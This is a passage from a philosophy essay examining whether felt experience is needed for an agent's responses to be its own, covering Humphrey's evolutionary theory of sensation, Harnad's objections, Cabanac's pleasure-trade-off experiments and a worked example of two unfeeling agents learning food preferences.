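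A tickle in the throat shows how this is supposed to work. The cough can be an automatic reflex, and Bruiger doesn't think the tickle causes it. The person learns from the tickle that her throat is irritated and that she is about to cough. She can then suppress the cough if she is at a concert, or get some water. Of the four senses of "own", the ability to revise and weigh fits this best, since the sensation lets her do something other than follow the reflex.

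Bruiger's account does less to explain why the response is hers. It begins with an organism that already has purposes of its own and uses them to explain why the organism would create experience. He says conscious states are only some of the states an organism produces for its own purposes. A fly that dodges a swatter has priorities but, on his view, feels nothing. If an organism's purposes belong to it before it feels anything, then feeling can't be what made them its own. Because the account presupposes ownership, a defender of premise 5 can't use it to show that ownership comes from experience. This isn't necessarily a fault in the account, since its aim is to explain experience.

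Bruiger asks why the executive could not work unconsciously. He answers that the senses supply ambiguous information, while action requires a definite decision. Conscious perception is definite in this way. For example, the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can appear to face either of two directions, appears to face only one at any moment. But a chess program also settles on one move after comparing uncertain estimates, so decisiveness doesn't seem to require experience. Bruiger admits that his appeal to fiat may strike some readers as circular.

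### What premise 5 requires

Only the caring sense includes anything that looks like feeling. If a response is an agent's own because it depends on the agent's needs, then the thirsty plant is a counterexample to premise 5, provided plants feel nothing. If the agent must also have learned the response, a slug might be a counterexample. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry presume that slugs are not conscious, and describe one that searches for food when hungry and learns which foods are poisonous. The chess program can revise and weigh its moves. These are real systems, so if they lack experience, they count against the claim that experience is needed in nature as well as the stronger claim that it is needed in principle.

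The argument must also use "own" in the same sense throughout. Premise 4 is easy to accept if it means only that an imposed rule doesn't give the agent a response of its own. Premise 5 is plausible if "own" implies caring. Someone who accepts the two premises in these different senses has been given no reason to accept the conclusion.

Using the caring sense in both premises avoids the equivocation but makes premise 4 more controversial. A voter might compare two candidates for an hour, feel nothing about either, and choose one. Many people would call this her own choice because she thought it through. A defender of the argument can reply that she must have cared about something, such as schools or taxes, or she would not have spent an hour comparing them. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on what caring is.

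### Caring without feeling

Some philosophers would say that caring consists in what an agent does and would do. A father still cares about his daughter during dreamless sleep, when he presumably feels nothing. He would wake if she cried, give up money and comfort for her, and try another way to help her if the first failed. It seems that a system that never felt anything could have the same pattern of priorities.

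A critic can answer that the sleeping father is a misleading example, because he would feel fear if his daughter were in danger. If he could never feel anything, perhaps only the behaviour of caring would be left. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry take this side when they discuss AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. They argue that rewards determine what the program does but have no value for it, because without experience there is "nobody for whom the reward means anything". They add that a system could want something of its own only if it had a sense of its existence as an agent and could learn flexibly about its internal states and possible actions. They don't mention feeling in either condition, so someone who believes in unfelt caring could try to describe a system that meets both.

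In *Consciousness makes things matter*, Lee (2024) defends the related claim that only a conscious being can be better or worse off, and answers the objection that plants seem to have an interest in getting water. But even if nothing can go well or badly for an unfeeling robot, the robot might still guard a child as persistently as her father would. If that counts as caring, premise 5 is false even in the sense of "own" that favors it most. If caring includes feeling by definition, the example doesn't refute premise 5, but only because of how we define the word, and we can still ask what the feeling would add to the guarding.

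## Humphrey's account of sensation as a bodily response

Animals may have evaluated things long before any of them felt anything. The British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who wrote *Phenomenal consciousness*, proposes that sensations began as bodily responses to stimuli, and that animals came to feel them only much later.

Humphrey (2000) starts from the distinction between sensation and perception drawn by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. For Reid, a woman who smells a rose has a sensation, the sweet smell in her nostrils, and a perception, the belief that there is a rose nearby. In Humphrey's version, perception represents the outside world neutrally, while sensation represents what is happening to the person and how she evaluates it. Someone who bites a sour fruit perceives that the fruit is sour and has a sensation of something sharp and nasty on her tongue.

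Humphrey's account puts sensory quality and valence together in a single state. Reid was more cautious and counted some sensations as neither pleasant nor painful. Humphrey thinks even colours come with an evaluation, and his experiments with monkeys provide some evidence. In *Nicholas Humphrey on the Invention of Consciousness*, a 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he describes putting monkeys in rooms of different colours. In a red room their hair stood on end and they fidgeted and urinated, while a blue room calmed them. The monkeys clearly evaluated the colours, though their behaviour doesn't show that they felt them.

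The philosopher Robert Van Gulick objected that the red of a Coke can looks like a feature of the can, not like something happening to him. Humphrey, in *In Reply*, asks him to walk towards the can until he sees only a red blur. Humphrey argues that because the can hasn't changed, the sensation must represent something else, the image at Van Gulick's eyes. But Van Gulick could answer that his distance from the can has changed, which is an equally neutral fact. Brain damage provides better evidence. Some patients apparently still experience colours but can't judge what colour an object is, and others can guess an object's colour while reporting no visual experience at all. If both reports are accurate, sensation and perception can each occur without the other.

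### From a wriggle to a sensation

Reid also noticed that "I feel a pain" and "I see a tree" have the same grammar, although the tree exists whether or not anyone sees it and the pain is nothing apart from the feeling of it. He concluded that to feel a pain is to be pained. Humphrey thinks even this is too passive, and prefers to say that the person is "paining". He compares having a pain in the hand with waving the hand. In both cases the person knows without checking that she is doing it, which part of her body she is doing it with, and that it is happening now. Humphrey explains the resemblance by supposing that sensations descend from bodily actions.

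Humphrey's account begins with an amoeba-like creature floating in an ancient sea. It wriggles one way when salt touches its surface and another way when red light falls on it. Natural selection has shaped each wriggle to suit the kind of stimulus and its importance for the animal's survival. Humphrey calls these responses of acceptance or rejection "sentition". At first they happen only where the stimulus arrives. Later in evolution, signals travel from the skin to a simple central brain, which sends back a command to wriggle. The response is still a reflex, and the animal has no inner record of the stimulus.

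As the animal's life gets more complicated, such a record would help it plan and decide. The command to wriggle already reflects where the stimulus is, what kind it is, and what to do about it. So the brain keeps a copy of the command, which takes less work than analysing the signals from the skin again.

Physiologists call this kind of copy of a command to the muscles an *efference copy*. It stays in the brain while the original goes out to the muscles. When people turn their eyes, the brain uses an efference copy to allow for the movement, which helps to explain why the room doesn't seem to swing round. There the brain uses the copy to predict the command's effect on the senses, whereas Humphrey's animal uses it to infer what set off the command, much as a pharmacist can often tell from prescriptions alone which illnesses are going round.

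This works only if different stimuli produce different commands. If salt and acid both caused the same recoil, the animal couldn't use the copy of the command to tell them apart. Humphrey therefore has to assume that the animal wriggles differently for each quality it can sense. This is more plausible for salt and red light than for the many flavours a person can tell apart.

Eventually the wriggles stop being useful, since an animal that moves about freely gains nothing by recoiling whenever red light falls on it. But it must keep issuing the commands, because it now relies on copies of them to keep track of what is happening to it. Humphrey (2000), in *The Privatization of Sensation*, proposes that the commands continued but no longer moved the body. Over many generations they ended closer and closer to the brain, until the whole response took place inside it. In the 2025 version, they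 end at the brain's map of the body, where signals from the sense organs come in.

The commands alter the incoming signals, which alter the next commands, and this loop can keep the activity going after the stimulus ends. Humphrey thinks this is why a sensation seems to fill a stretch of time and not just an instant. He calls this stretch the "thick moment" and compares it to the sound of a piano with the sustaining pedal down.

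The last step is for the loop to settle into an *attractor*, a state or pattern that a system tends towards and returns to after a small disturbance, as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom. An attractor can also be a repeating pattern, such as a steady heartbeat. Activity in Humphrey's loop depends on what happened a moment earlier, and the equations for systems with such delays allow extremely complicated patterns. He suggests that the animal reads one of these patterns as a sensation with a felt quality. The pattern for red doesn't have to be red itself, just as the pages of *Moby-Dick* don't have to be shaped like a whale to describe one.

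Loops of this kind tend to be either on or off. When someone holds a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, for example, the howl starts suddenly and stops only when something breaks the circuit. In the interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Humphrey says he therefore expects experience to be all or nothing, and to have appeared fairly quickly in evolution. Dennett thought experience came in degrees.

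### Evaluation before feeling

If this history is roughly right, animals sorted good from bad before any of them had experiences. *Phenomenal consciousness* describes even the earliest animal as acting out what the stimulation means to it. According to the third premise of the argument from information, something further must relate the object to the subject. In Humphrey's account, a reflex does this. The feeling comes later, as a reading of a response already under way, so it can't have made the first responses possible.

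A defender of the argument can reply that these first wriggles were not the animal's own responses. Natural selection produced them, and the animal could no more revise them than a person can decide not to have a knee jerk. Premise 4 excludes such responses. Experience might still be necessary when an animal has to deliberate, for example about whether to cross a painful patch of salt to reach food.

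But Humphrey's own sequence makes this hard to maintain. He introduces the copied command because it helps with planning and decisions, and in 2025 he says that the copy had no felt quality at first. (In 2000 he was less clear, and described the animal's reading of its commands as an "experience or proto-experience".) The felt quality appears only after the response has turned inward and the loop has formed. By then animals have long been using unfelt evaluations to make decisions.

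The copied order to recoil also differs from the signal "Water reserves = 3%", which gave the Planner in the forum essay no reason to act. The order contains an instruction as well as a fact. The essay's author would probably answer that a copied order is still just data, and that the Planner can ask why it should care that part of the brain has ordered a recoil. That seems a fair question, but if a copied order can't motivate the Planner, it isn't obvious why the same order should motivate it when looped, unless we already assume that the loop feels like something and that the feeling motivates.

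By 2025 Humphrey had gone further and assigned judgement and choice to what he calls cognitive consciousness. He borrows the idea from global workspace theory, in which the brain makes selected information available to many of its processes at once. Cognitive consciousness is close to Block's access consciousness, and Humphrey thinks it requires no felt quality. He believes bees, frogs and octopuses have it but feel nothing. He also discusses Helen, a monkey who learned to get about by sight after losing her visual cortex. When she paused in front of an obstacle and leaned one way and then the other, he thinks she was choosing without visual experience. If he's right, deliberate responses don't need experience either, at least if "deliberate" means only that the animal weighs the alternatives.

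### A self that matters to itself

Humphrey must then explain what experience is for. His earlier answer, which he shared with the psychologist Richard Gregory, was that sensations "flag the present". Perception relies on memory and guesswork to build a model of the world, and a perceiver could get lost in that model. Sensation ties the perceiver to what is happening here and now.

Humphrey recognised that this doesn't explain why red feels the way it does, since a different quality could mark the present equally well. He compared the quality of a sensation to the direction a clock's hands turn. The hands could just as well go the other way, but clockmakers kept the direction in which shadows move on sundials in the northern hemisphere. Similarly, he thought that red feels as it does because of how our distant ancestors wriggled, and that natural selection could no longer affect the quality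 of the wriggles once they had moved inside the brain.

Humphrey has since changed his mind about this. In the 2025 version of his theory, natural selection continues to act on the loops after they become private, and small changes in wiring produce large changes in how sensations feel. Selection can act on how sensations feel only if the feeling affects survival, so he now needs to identify a benefit that the earlier theory didn't require.

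Humphrey asks what people would be missing if all their senses worked without any felt quality, and he answers that they themselves would be missing. His main evidence is a patient known as DB, who could guess where objects were in a region where he reported seeing nothing, but didn't regard this ability as his own. If every sense were like that, Humphrey thinks, a person would have no sense of self. He quotes Hume, who said that whenever he looked for himself he found only some particular perception, such as heat, cold, love or pain.

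An animal with such a self begins to matter to itself. It also comes to believe that other members of its species have selves like its own, and can work out what they feel by imagining itself in their place. In the interview Humphrey adds that such animals will seek sensations for their own sake. Small children do this when they get into everything within reach, and he thinks adults never entirely stop.

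In the argument from information, the taste of a fruit lets the eater form a response to it. In Humphrey's theory, she could choose between fruits without any felt taste, and experience has a different function. It gives her the sense that she is somebody and that what happens to her is important. This sense may well change what she does, since she will have more reason to stay alive and new things to want, but the effect is indirect.

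Someone who understands "own" in the caring sense might still welcome the theory. Perhaps a response belongs to an agent only if the agent matters to itself, and perhaps only feeling makes this possible. DB's case supports this only weakly, because he disowned his ability to see, not what he wanted or did. *Phenomenal consciousness* also suggests that such patients may fail to recognise what they know about the blind region because normal vision in the rest of the visual field dominates. If so, DB might have felt that the ability wasn't his because of the contrast between the two regions, and not simply because the sensation was missing.

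Humphrey also hasn't shown that a creature must feel something to have beliefs about its own importance and about other minds, which are the source of the benefits he lists. On The Jim Rutt Show, he says that an unfeeling mind might come to understand others in some other way, though this isn't what happened in nature. That is consistent with the claim that humans use experience to understand others, but counts against the claim that any possible agent would need experience to do so.

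### Why the copy should be felt

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad commented on Humphrey's 2000 paper in the same journal issue. In *Correlation vs. Causality* (Harnad 2000), he goes through the evolutionary story and asks at each stage why anything should feel like something. Humphrey had written that the first animals reacted to harmful things with an "ow!". Harnad argues that if the "ow" is only a recoil, the story doesn't yet include feeling. If it is a cry of pain, Humphrey has assumed what he set out to explain. Harnad likewise argues that an animal that "wriggles redly" is just one that wriggles when the light is red.

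An animal may well need the copied command as an internal record of what is happening to it, and may use that record to plan, but Harnad again sees no reason why the record should be felt. He doesn't think the loop explains the feeling either. He says he could easily build self-sustaining loops that fit Humphrey's description, and asks why the loops in an animal's brain should be conscious if his are not.

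Humphrey replied that this objection would defeat any theory. If engineers built a machine to his design and it behaved exactly as he predicted, he argued, Harnad would say that this confirmed only what the machine did, so no result could ever count in favour of the theory. Humphrey compared him to churchmen who admitted that natural selection could have produced living things but denied that it had. Harnad answered that the comparison works the other way round. Natural selection, he said, explains living things completely and leaves nothing for God to do. An account of the brain's functions would likewise explain behaviour completely and leave nothing for feelings to do, yet feelings undoubtedly exist.

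Harnad seems to be right that planning doesn't need a felt copy, and Humphrey more or less concedes this in his later view that the copy was unfelt at first. But that doesn't mean feelings do nothing in people. If sensations are patterns in these loops, they have whatever effects the patterns have, just as the water in Block's hydraulic computer has effects.

Humphrey lacks evidence that these attractors exist. He admits in the interview that nobody has yet observed them in a living brain, and he calls his account a just-so story. In print he has described it as a "cartoon" and as "something of a try-on" that can be only partly right. He defends it as a proof of principle that a physical process could have led to experience by plausible steps. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks no such explanation is possible, but it gives little reason to believe that experience arose this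 way.

Even so, a wriggle that isn't felt raises the same problem for premise 5 as the thirsty plant does, whether or not the copy and the loop followed.

### Mammals, birds and everyone else

Humphrey suspects that only mammals and birds have experiences, and that experience began with warm-blooded animals around 200 million years ago. One of his reasons is that nerve signals travel faster in a warmer body. Their speed rises by about 5 per cent for each extra degree Celsius, so an increase in body temperature from 15 to 37 degrees nearly triples it. This shortens the delay in a feedback loop and makes its activity more likely to sustain itself. His other reason is that warm-blooded animals can be active at night and in winter, and he thinks this independence gave them more use for a sense of self.

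The physical reason seems weak, because the delay in a loop also depends on its length, and a bee's brain is tiny. Some lizards also warm themselves in the sun until they are as hot as a mammal.

Humphrey also relies on behaviour. He looks for animals that seek out sensations for pleasure, have a lasting sense of who they are, and understand what others feel. He finds these signs in chimpanzees, dogs and parrots but not in frogs, lizards or lobsters. Octopuses are very intelligent, but he thinks they don't enjoy sensations for their own sake or take an interest in one another's minds.

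Others disagree. British law now recognises lobsters and octopuses as sentient, and the biologist Lars Chittka thinks bumblebees roll small balls around for fun. Humphrey says on The Jim Rutt Show that he isn't convinced by the evidence about the bees, though he thinks play is a good place to look for evidence of sentience.

But these tests look for the benefits that Humphrey thinks experience brings, and an animal might have experiences without those benefits. An octopus that never played might still be in pain. Harnad gives the example of the amphioxus, a small fish-like animal. If it aches when pinched, it has an experience, even if it has no idea of itself and never feels anything else.

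Humphrey thinks bees and octopuses do not feel, but his critics disagree. These animals join the slug and the chess program as possible counterexamples to the claim that experience is needed in nature only if he is right.

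## The account of felt experience as the source of an agent's values

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry argue that the experience of eating has a value of its own, beyond what the food does for the body. They compare two ways a hospital can feed a patient, through a vein or with a tray of food. She gets the nutrients either way, but most patients would probably rather eat, even if the food is bad.

Humphrey thought that animals could make choices without feeling anything, and that feeling gave them a sense of their own importance. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry propose instead that a person prefers one thing to another because of what it is like for her to experience each, a hypothesis they call *phenomenal worthiness*. They later worked out an evolutionary history for the hypothesis with Léa Moncoucy and Krzysztof Dołęga, in *The value of consciousness*. If the hypothesis is right, it directly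 supports premise 5, because what a fruit is to someone would largely consist in how it feels to eat it.

### How feelings could stand in for fitness

In biology, an organism's *fitness* is roughly its average contribution to the next generation's gene pool. No animal can find out its own fitness, because that depends on facts it can't learn, such as how many offspring its rivals will have. It also can't find out how much a habit helps it survive, since that may depend on how stable its surroundings are. So a hare can't choose where to feed by working out which field would most increase its fitness.

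A hare can go by how things feel when it chooses what to eat. Hares that enjoyed nutritious plants and disliked poisonous ones would have left more descendants than hares with the opposite tastes. Over many generations, useful things would therefore have come to feel pleasant and harmful things unpleasant. The hare doesn't need to understand any of this. It eats because hunger is unpleasant and eating is pleasant.

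The physiologist Michel Cabanac collected evidence that pleasure follows the body's needs. *Pleasure the common currency* (Cabanac, 1992) reports that people whose bodies were too cold found moderate heat on the skin pleasant and cold unpleasant, while overheated people had the opposite reaction. Once their temperature was back to normal, they felt almost indifferent to both. A flavour that pleases a hungry person may also leave her indifferent after a large meal. The stimulus is the same each time, so its valence must depend on how it relates to the person's body. Some feelings don't fit this pattern. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry admit that they can't satisfactorily explain the role of chronic pain, which can last for years when there is nothing useful to do about it.

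A signal is useless unless something responds to it. *The value of consciousness* borrows the term *consumer systems* for the processes that use these feelings as signals. The simplest help an animal get away from whatever is hurting it. More complex ones let it recognise and remember what hurt it, so that it can stay away next time. The paper adds that a signal feels like something only if suitable consumer systems use it, and it cites pain asymbolia, in which people notice pain but don't mind it.

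This last claim is awkward for the theory. If a signal becomes a feeling because other systems use it to learn and choose, then the use seems to explain the feeling, not the other way round. One could answer that the feeling is the signal in use. Feelings would then have effects, but a critic would ask why a signal couldn't be used in the same way without any feeling.

The paper's evidence on this point comes from experiments by Skora and colleagues, which suggest that people can't learn to act for a reward without being aware of the shapes that predict it. *The value of consciousness* conjectures that this is because people must feel a reward to make full use of it. But being aware of a shape is different from feeling pleasure in a reward. People who aren't aware of the shape also lack access to the information as well as the experience, as in the cases Block criticised.

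In the final step, feelings become goals, as sweetness does for people who eat sugar until it harms them. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry compare this to Goodhart's law in economics, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If a school drills its pupils for an exam, their marks rise but become a poorer guide to what they know. Likewise, pleasure began as a rough measure of fitness and became less accurate when animals started to pursue it for its own sake. An agent can therefore act against its own fitness, as BASE jumpers do when they parachute from cliffs and buildings for the thrill. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry's answer to Dennett's question is that such people act for reasons of their own.

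### A common currency

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry suggest that experience provides a common currency, much as Veit thinks pleasure and pain do. A walk with friends has little in common with an evening at home with a book, but most people can easily say which they would prefer. If each experience has a value for the person, she can rank even very different ones.

Cabanac had already turned this idea into a rule. Suppose that going out to eat would raise an animal's pleasure in food from *a* to *A*, and that leaving its shelter would lower its comfort from *B* to *b*. Displeasure counts as a negative number. The animal will go out if

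A + b > a + B,

which is the same as A − a > B − b. In other words, it goes if it gains more pleasure from the food than it loses by leaving the shelter. If the food raises its pleasure from 1 to 6 and the cold lowers its comfort from 2 to −2, it gains 5 and loses 4, so it goes.

Cabanac tested the rule on twelve people with a video game and a cold room. In one session they played the game for an hour and rated their pleasure every five minutes. In another they sat in the room while its temperature fell from 25 to 7 °C, and rated how pleasant or unpleasant it felt. In a third they played in the cooling room and could leave whenever they liked. Cabanac used the earlier ratings to calculate when the discomfort of the cold would cancel out the pleasure of the game, which is when the rule predicted they would leave. The predicted and actual times correlated at 0.98, and people typically stayed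 about five minutes longer than predicted. He suggests that they needed this time to make up their minds. Their heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature did not predict when they would leave.

This is good evidence that people's reports of pleasure and discomfort predict how they will choose between very different things, but weaker evidence that the feelings themselves determined their choices. The participants' brains might have calculated an unfelt value for staying, and used it both to produce the ratings and to decide when to leave. Cabanac thinks that people are hardly conscious of adding up their pleasures. Researchers on decision-making also describe value as a number on a common scale, and Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry acknowledge that most of these researchers' models predict behaviour successfully without including experience, so even if there is a common currency, it might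 not be felt.

### Rats that left a warm shelter

In 1983, Cabanac and Johnson published the best-known animal experiment on this kind of trade-off. They trained rats for several weeks to eat only between ten in the morning and noon. The rats also learned to expect especially tasty food once a week at the end of a zigzag maze, 16 metres from their shelter. On test days the shelter was warm and had unlimited ordinary laboratory food, but the maze was at −15 °C, with moving air that made it feel even colder.

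The rats still ran out to the tasty food, ate a short meal, rushed back to warm up, and went out again. With the tastiest foods, they ate up to half of that day's nutrients in cold that would have killed them if they had stayed out. For less tasty foods, they made only one or two trips and stayed out for less time. Their body temperature didn't fall dangerously, but they rubbed their ears and bare skin, and some got frostbite on their ears and tails.

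The rats were not short of food, so hunger alone can't explain why they ran. Their behaviour also depended on how good the food was, which suggests that they were weighing its quality against the cold. A later experiment makes it less likely that they were seeking energy. Swiergiel and Cabanac (1988), in *Influence de la richesse énergétique de l'aliment sur le comportement alimentaire*, had seven rats feed at −15 °C on food with different amounts of energy. The rats ate the same mass whatever its energy content and lost weight when the food was diluted. This fits the idea that they relied on a proxy for nutrition, such as taste.

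*The value of consciousness* describes the rats in the maze as willingly exchanging discomfort for later pleasure. The experiment doesn't show this, though it may well be true. Cabanac measured people's pleasure by asking them to rate it, a method he recommended because it keeps "pleasure" from simply meaning whatever the subject chose. He had no separate measure for rats and inferred their pleasure from their choices. Saying that they ran because the pleasure outweighed the cold therefore adds little to the observation that they ran. The ear-rubbing is some independent evidence that the cold bothered them, though a body could also protect itself from frost without feeling it.

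### What drives a choice and what is chosen

The theory claims both that feelings drive our choices and that feelings are what we choose, but either claim could be true without the other. Suppose a baby's crying wakes his mother. Her distress at the sound gets her out of bed, but she wants the baby to be comfortable. If all she wanted was to stop feeling distressed, she could put in earplugs. In her case the first claim is true and the second is false. The reverse can also happen, as when someone books a roller-coaster ride for next summer because he wants the thrill, but doesn't feel much while booking it.

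Anyone who makes the first claim has to explain how a feeling could drive anything if neurons control the body. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry reject dualism and think that brain activity entirely produces experience. They rely on an argument from the philosopher Christian List, which starts from the fact that different patterns of neural activity can produce the same mental state. For example, a thirsty woman pours a glass of water. If a few of her neurons had fired differently but she had been just as thirsty, she would still have poured it. If she had not been thirsty, she wouldn't have. So her thirst, rather than the exact pattern of firing, made the difference to what she did.

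List's argument works well against the view that only neurons ever cause behaviour, because it shows that general states of a system can be causes. But it does not show that it matters whether those states are felt. A laptop that dims its screen when its battery is low would do so regardless of the exact arrangement of its electrons, and nobody thinks the laptop feels anything.

The second claim is true of some choices. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry mention a child who pricks her palm with a needle just to see how it feels, and dogs that repeatedly drag a plank up a snowy slope so that they can ride it down. The child clearly wants an experience, even though it is unpleasant. But the theory needs more than a few such cases. People often do things that reduce their fitness, but that doesn't show that they are pursuing a feeling. A woman who spends her savings and weekends restoring an old boat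 may end up with fewer children than her neighbours, yet she might just want the boat to sail again.

A thought experiment used to support the theory makes this problem worse. The philosopher Charles Siewert asked whether people would agree to become zombies for a large reward. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry think most people would refuse, which suggests we value experience very highly. But they allow that someone might accept to save the life of a person she loved or to cure cancer. She would never feel any joy or relief at the result, so she must want something other than her own feelings.

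The argument about objects also faces a difficulty. If the woman with the fruit wants only the pleasure of eating it, a pill that gave her the same pleasure would do just as well, and she is responding to her experience instead of the fruit. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry define intrinsic value as the value something has for its own sake, and say money lacks it because we want money only for what it can bring. Yet they describe an ice cream as intrinsically valuable because people enjoy eating it. By their own definition, the enjoyment would have intrinsic value and the ice cream would be more like money. *The value of consciousness* more or less accepts this, since it argues that when feelings become goals, they matter in themselves and no longer for what they represent.

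Premise 4 requires a response that comes from what the object is to the subject. The fruit may be a source of pleasure to her, which would satisfy the premise, but this kind of description seems too thin for many of the things people care about. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He argued that most of us would not plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry discuss a version in which the only alternative to the machine is to become a zombie, and find it obvious that one should plug in. That may be right, but it shows only that having experience is better than having none.

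### Johnston on the appeal of things

In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) argues that we need affect, meaning feelings that draw us to things or repel us, to see the specific ways in which a person, an animal or a situation is appealing or repellent. Without such feelings, he thinks, the world looks more neutral than it is. He begins with an observation about reference letters. A letter that praises a candidate only in general terms makes readers suspect that its author doesn't really admire her, since someone who does will usually mention particular things, perhaps including a small flaw.

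Johnston calls what we would miss the *sensuous values*. These are much more specific than beauty or charm in general. They include the exact way one face is charming or one smell is foul. He compares them to cherry red, which a person must have seen to judge much about it. Not all of them require strong feelings, and sometimes the right response is a cool appraisal.

If this is correct, the woman's pleasure makes her aware of the fruit's appeal, and she wants the fruit because of that appeal, not for the pleasure. Feeling can then drive her choice even though the fruit is what she chooses. The view also fits the argument from information well. Johnston believes that the appeal is there whether or not anybody notices it, but that nobody can grasp it in detail without feeling. The appeal would then be a real feature of the fruit that objective information leaves out.

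Johnston also thinks that feelings have an authority that mere urges lack. The philosopher Donald Davidson explained intentional actions by a belief and a desire, and he counted as a desire nearly anything that could move a person to act, including an urge to drink a can of paint. Johnston replies that a whim can make sense of choosing one computer game over another, but not of drinking paint. A feeling often makes a person's desire immediately intelligible. This helps a defender of premise 4, who has to explain why some strong cravings don't seem to be a person's own.

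This account also suggests an answer to Scanlon, who held that a thirsty person drinks because she judges that she has a reason to. Johnston argues that people often can't make such judgements until they have felt the value. For example, if a friend doubts that a song is any good, playing it to him helps more than listing its merits.

Johnston's main opponents are projectivists, who think that nothing is appealing or disgusting in itself and that we project our feelings onto a neutral world. They can tell an evolutionary story much like the one about the hares. Our ancestors who felt revulsion at rotting carcasses caught fewer infections, so the feeling spread, although the carcasses weren't disgusting beforehand. Johnston answers that the same facts fit his view, on which our ancestors survived because they could detect that carcasses were disgusting. He claims only that evolution doesn't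 favour projectivism, not that this refutes it.

But vultures seem to like carcasses. Johnston accepts this and says a place can contain different values for different animals to discover. Perhaps vultures notice something attractive in carrion that we can't. This would let both creatures in the fruit case be right, but if every liking counts as discovering some value, it's hard to see what would count as a mistake, or how detecting an appeal differs from simply reacting to a thing.

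A more modest view is dispositionalism, on which a fruit's appeal is its tendency to please creatures of a certain kind. Wedgwood (2001), in *Sensing values?*, argues that Johnston has not shown that his own theory explains the facts better than either dispositionalism or projectivism. Wedgwood adds that feelings might reveal objective values even if we don't literally sense them. Carman, in *What's really disgusting*, also thinks Johnston was wrong to rule out dispositionalism.

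The modest view may be enough to answer the objection about objects. A person who wants a fruit because it is delicious to creatures like her is responding to the fruit and to what it is to her. The drawback is that a food scientist who hated fruit could establish by experiment that it tends to please people, and could include this in the description. Objective information would then no longer leave out the appeal, although the woman might still need to taste the fruit before the fact moved her.

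### Valence and consciousness as separate traits

Even if feelings show us the appeal of objects, they could do so because of their valence rather than because we experience it. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich raises a similar problem in *Consciousness at sea*, which discusses several theories that explain consciousness by the usefulness of valence, including Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry's. She supposes for the sake of argument that valence helped animals survive, and asks whether it follows that consciousness did too.

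Her answer depends on what valence is. On what the philosopher Peter Carruthers calls the hedonic account, valence is a felt quality, so it can't exist unfelt. On the account he prefers, valence is a representation of how good or bad something is for the animal. Such a representation might cause or contribute to an experience, but it could also exist without one.

Sea slugs are a problem for the theory whether or not they feel valence. They have a circuit that marks what they sense as rewarding or aversive, controls whether they approach or withdraw, and strengthens their memories of what mattered. If this is valence and valence is always felt, then sea slugs have experiences. *Consciousness at sea* points out that if approach and withdrawal are reliable signs of valence, the same may be true even of bacteria. But Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry presume that slugs are not conscious, and say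 that bacteria don't care about their food. If sea slugs have valence but feel nothing, then valence can guide learning and choice without experience. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry could deny that the circuit involves valence, but they would then have to say what it lacks, and "feeling" would not be an informative answer.

Showing that valence is always felt in every animal on Earth would not establish that the feeling has a function. Mikhalevich imagines that all feathers are blue because of some quirk in how they develop. Every bird's wing would then be blue, but a bird with red feathers would fly just as well, so the colour would have no function in flight. Experience might likewise accompany valence as a by-product, which evolution kept only because it came with something useful.

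Experience may still do something now. *Consciousness at sea* distinguishes what a trait does during an animal's life from what it evolved for. Experience might have begun as a by-product of valence and later become useful in complex decisions, much as feathers may have kept animals warm before any of them flew. The claim that people use experience to form their responses is about what experience does today, so it could be true however experience originated. But we can still ask whether someone would choose any differently if we could remove the feeling from her valence and leave everything else as it was.

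*The value of consciousness* bases its reply on the claim that feelings become goals. When people pursue pleasure, they are trying to repeat a sensation they remember enjoying, not to stimulate the opioid receptors in their brains, even though the pleasure depends on these. The paper concludes that the experience has an effect beyond that of the processes underlying it. The argument does not establish this, because someone can want a glass of water without wanting it under the description "a glass of H₂O", even though water is nothing more than H₂O.

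The reply works better against the analogy with blue feathers. Mikhalevich notes that the feathers' colour might help attract mates, even though it does nothing for flight. If birds chose partners for their blueness, the colour would affect their behaviour and which of them had young. In the same way, a feeling that started as a mere accompaniment could begin to have effects once animals sought it out. Experience would then play a role in at least some human choices, such as the child's with the needle. But this assumes that the feeling itself attracts people, rather than an internal signal that would attract them just as strongly if they never felt it.

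## Whether evaluation without feeling could do the same work

The main objection to premise 5 is that it is easy to design a signal that ranks foods without any feeling. If such a signal can relate a fruit to an agent as well as a feeling can, then experience is not the only thing that supplies what an object is to a subject.

### Two agents that calculate

Two simple agents, A and B, receive the same list of a fruit's properties. Each multiplies the amount of every property by a weight, adds up the results, and eats the fruit if the total is above zero. The weights depend on what the agent's body needs. A is short of energy, so it gives sugar a large weight. B has plenty of energy, so it gains little from sugar and can avoid acid without running short.

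| Property | Amount in the fruit | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Acid | 5 | −1 | −2 |
| Sulphur smell | 1 | −3 | −3 |

A's total is 16 − 5 − 3 = 8, so it eats the fruit. B's total is 4 − 10 − 3 = −9, so it doesn't. They have the same information but respond differently, and the weights are the "something further" that premise 3 requires.

So far the agents are just thermostats with more dials, but they can also learn. After eating, each measures the effect on its body, counting energy as positive and damage to the gut as negative. It then corrects each weight by this rule:

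new weight = old weight + 0.01 × (measured effect − predicted total) × amount of the property

Suppose the fruit upsets A's stomach, and A measures an effect of −2 after predicting 8. The difference of −10 lowers its weights to 1.2 for sugar, −1.5 for acid and −3.1 for sulphur. The next fruit of this kind scores −1, so A refuses it. B tries a piece despite the low score, because designers often make learning programs sample options they would otherwise never explore. B digests it well and measures an effect of 3, which differs from its prediction by 12. Its weights become 1.46 for sugar, −1.4 for acid and −2.88 for sulphur. The next fruit scores 1.8, so B eats it.

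Both responses have now reversed because of what the fruit did to each agent. No step in the calculation refers to felt experience. Anyone could do it with pencil and paper, and nobody thinks that writing out the steps would produce any enjoyment of the fruit.

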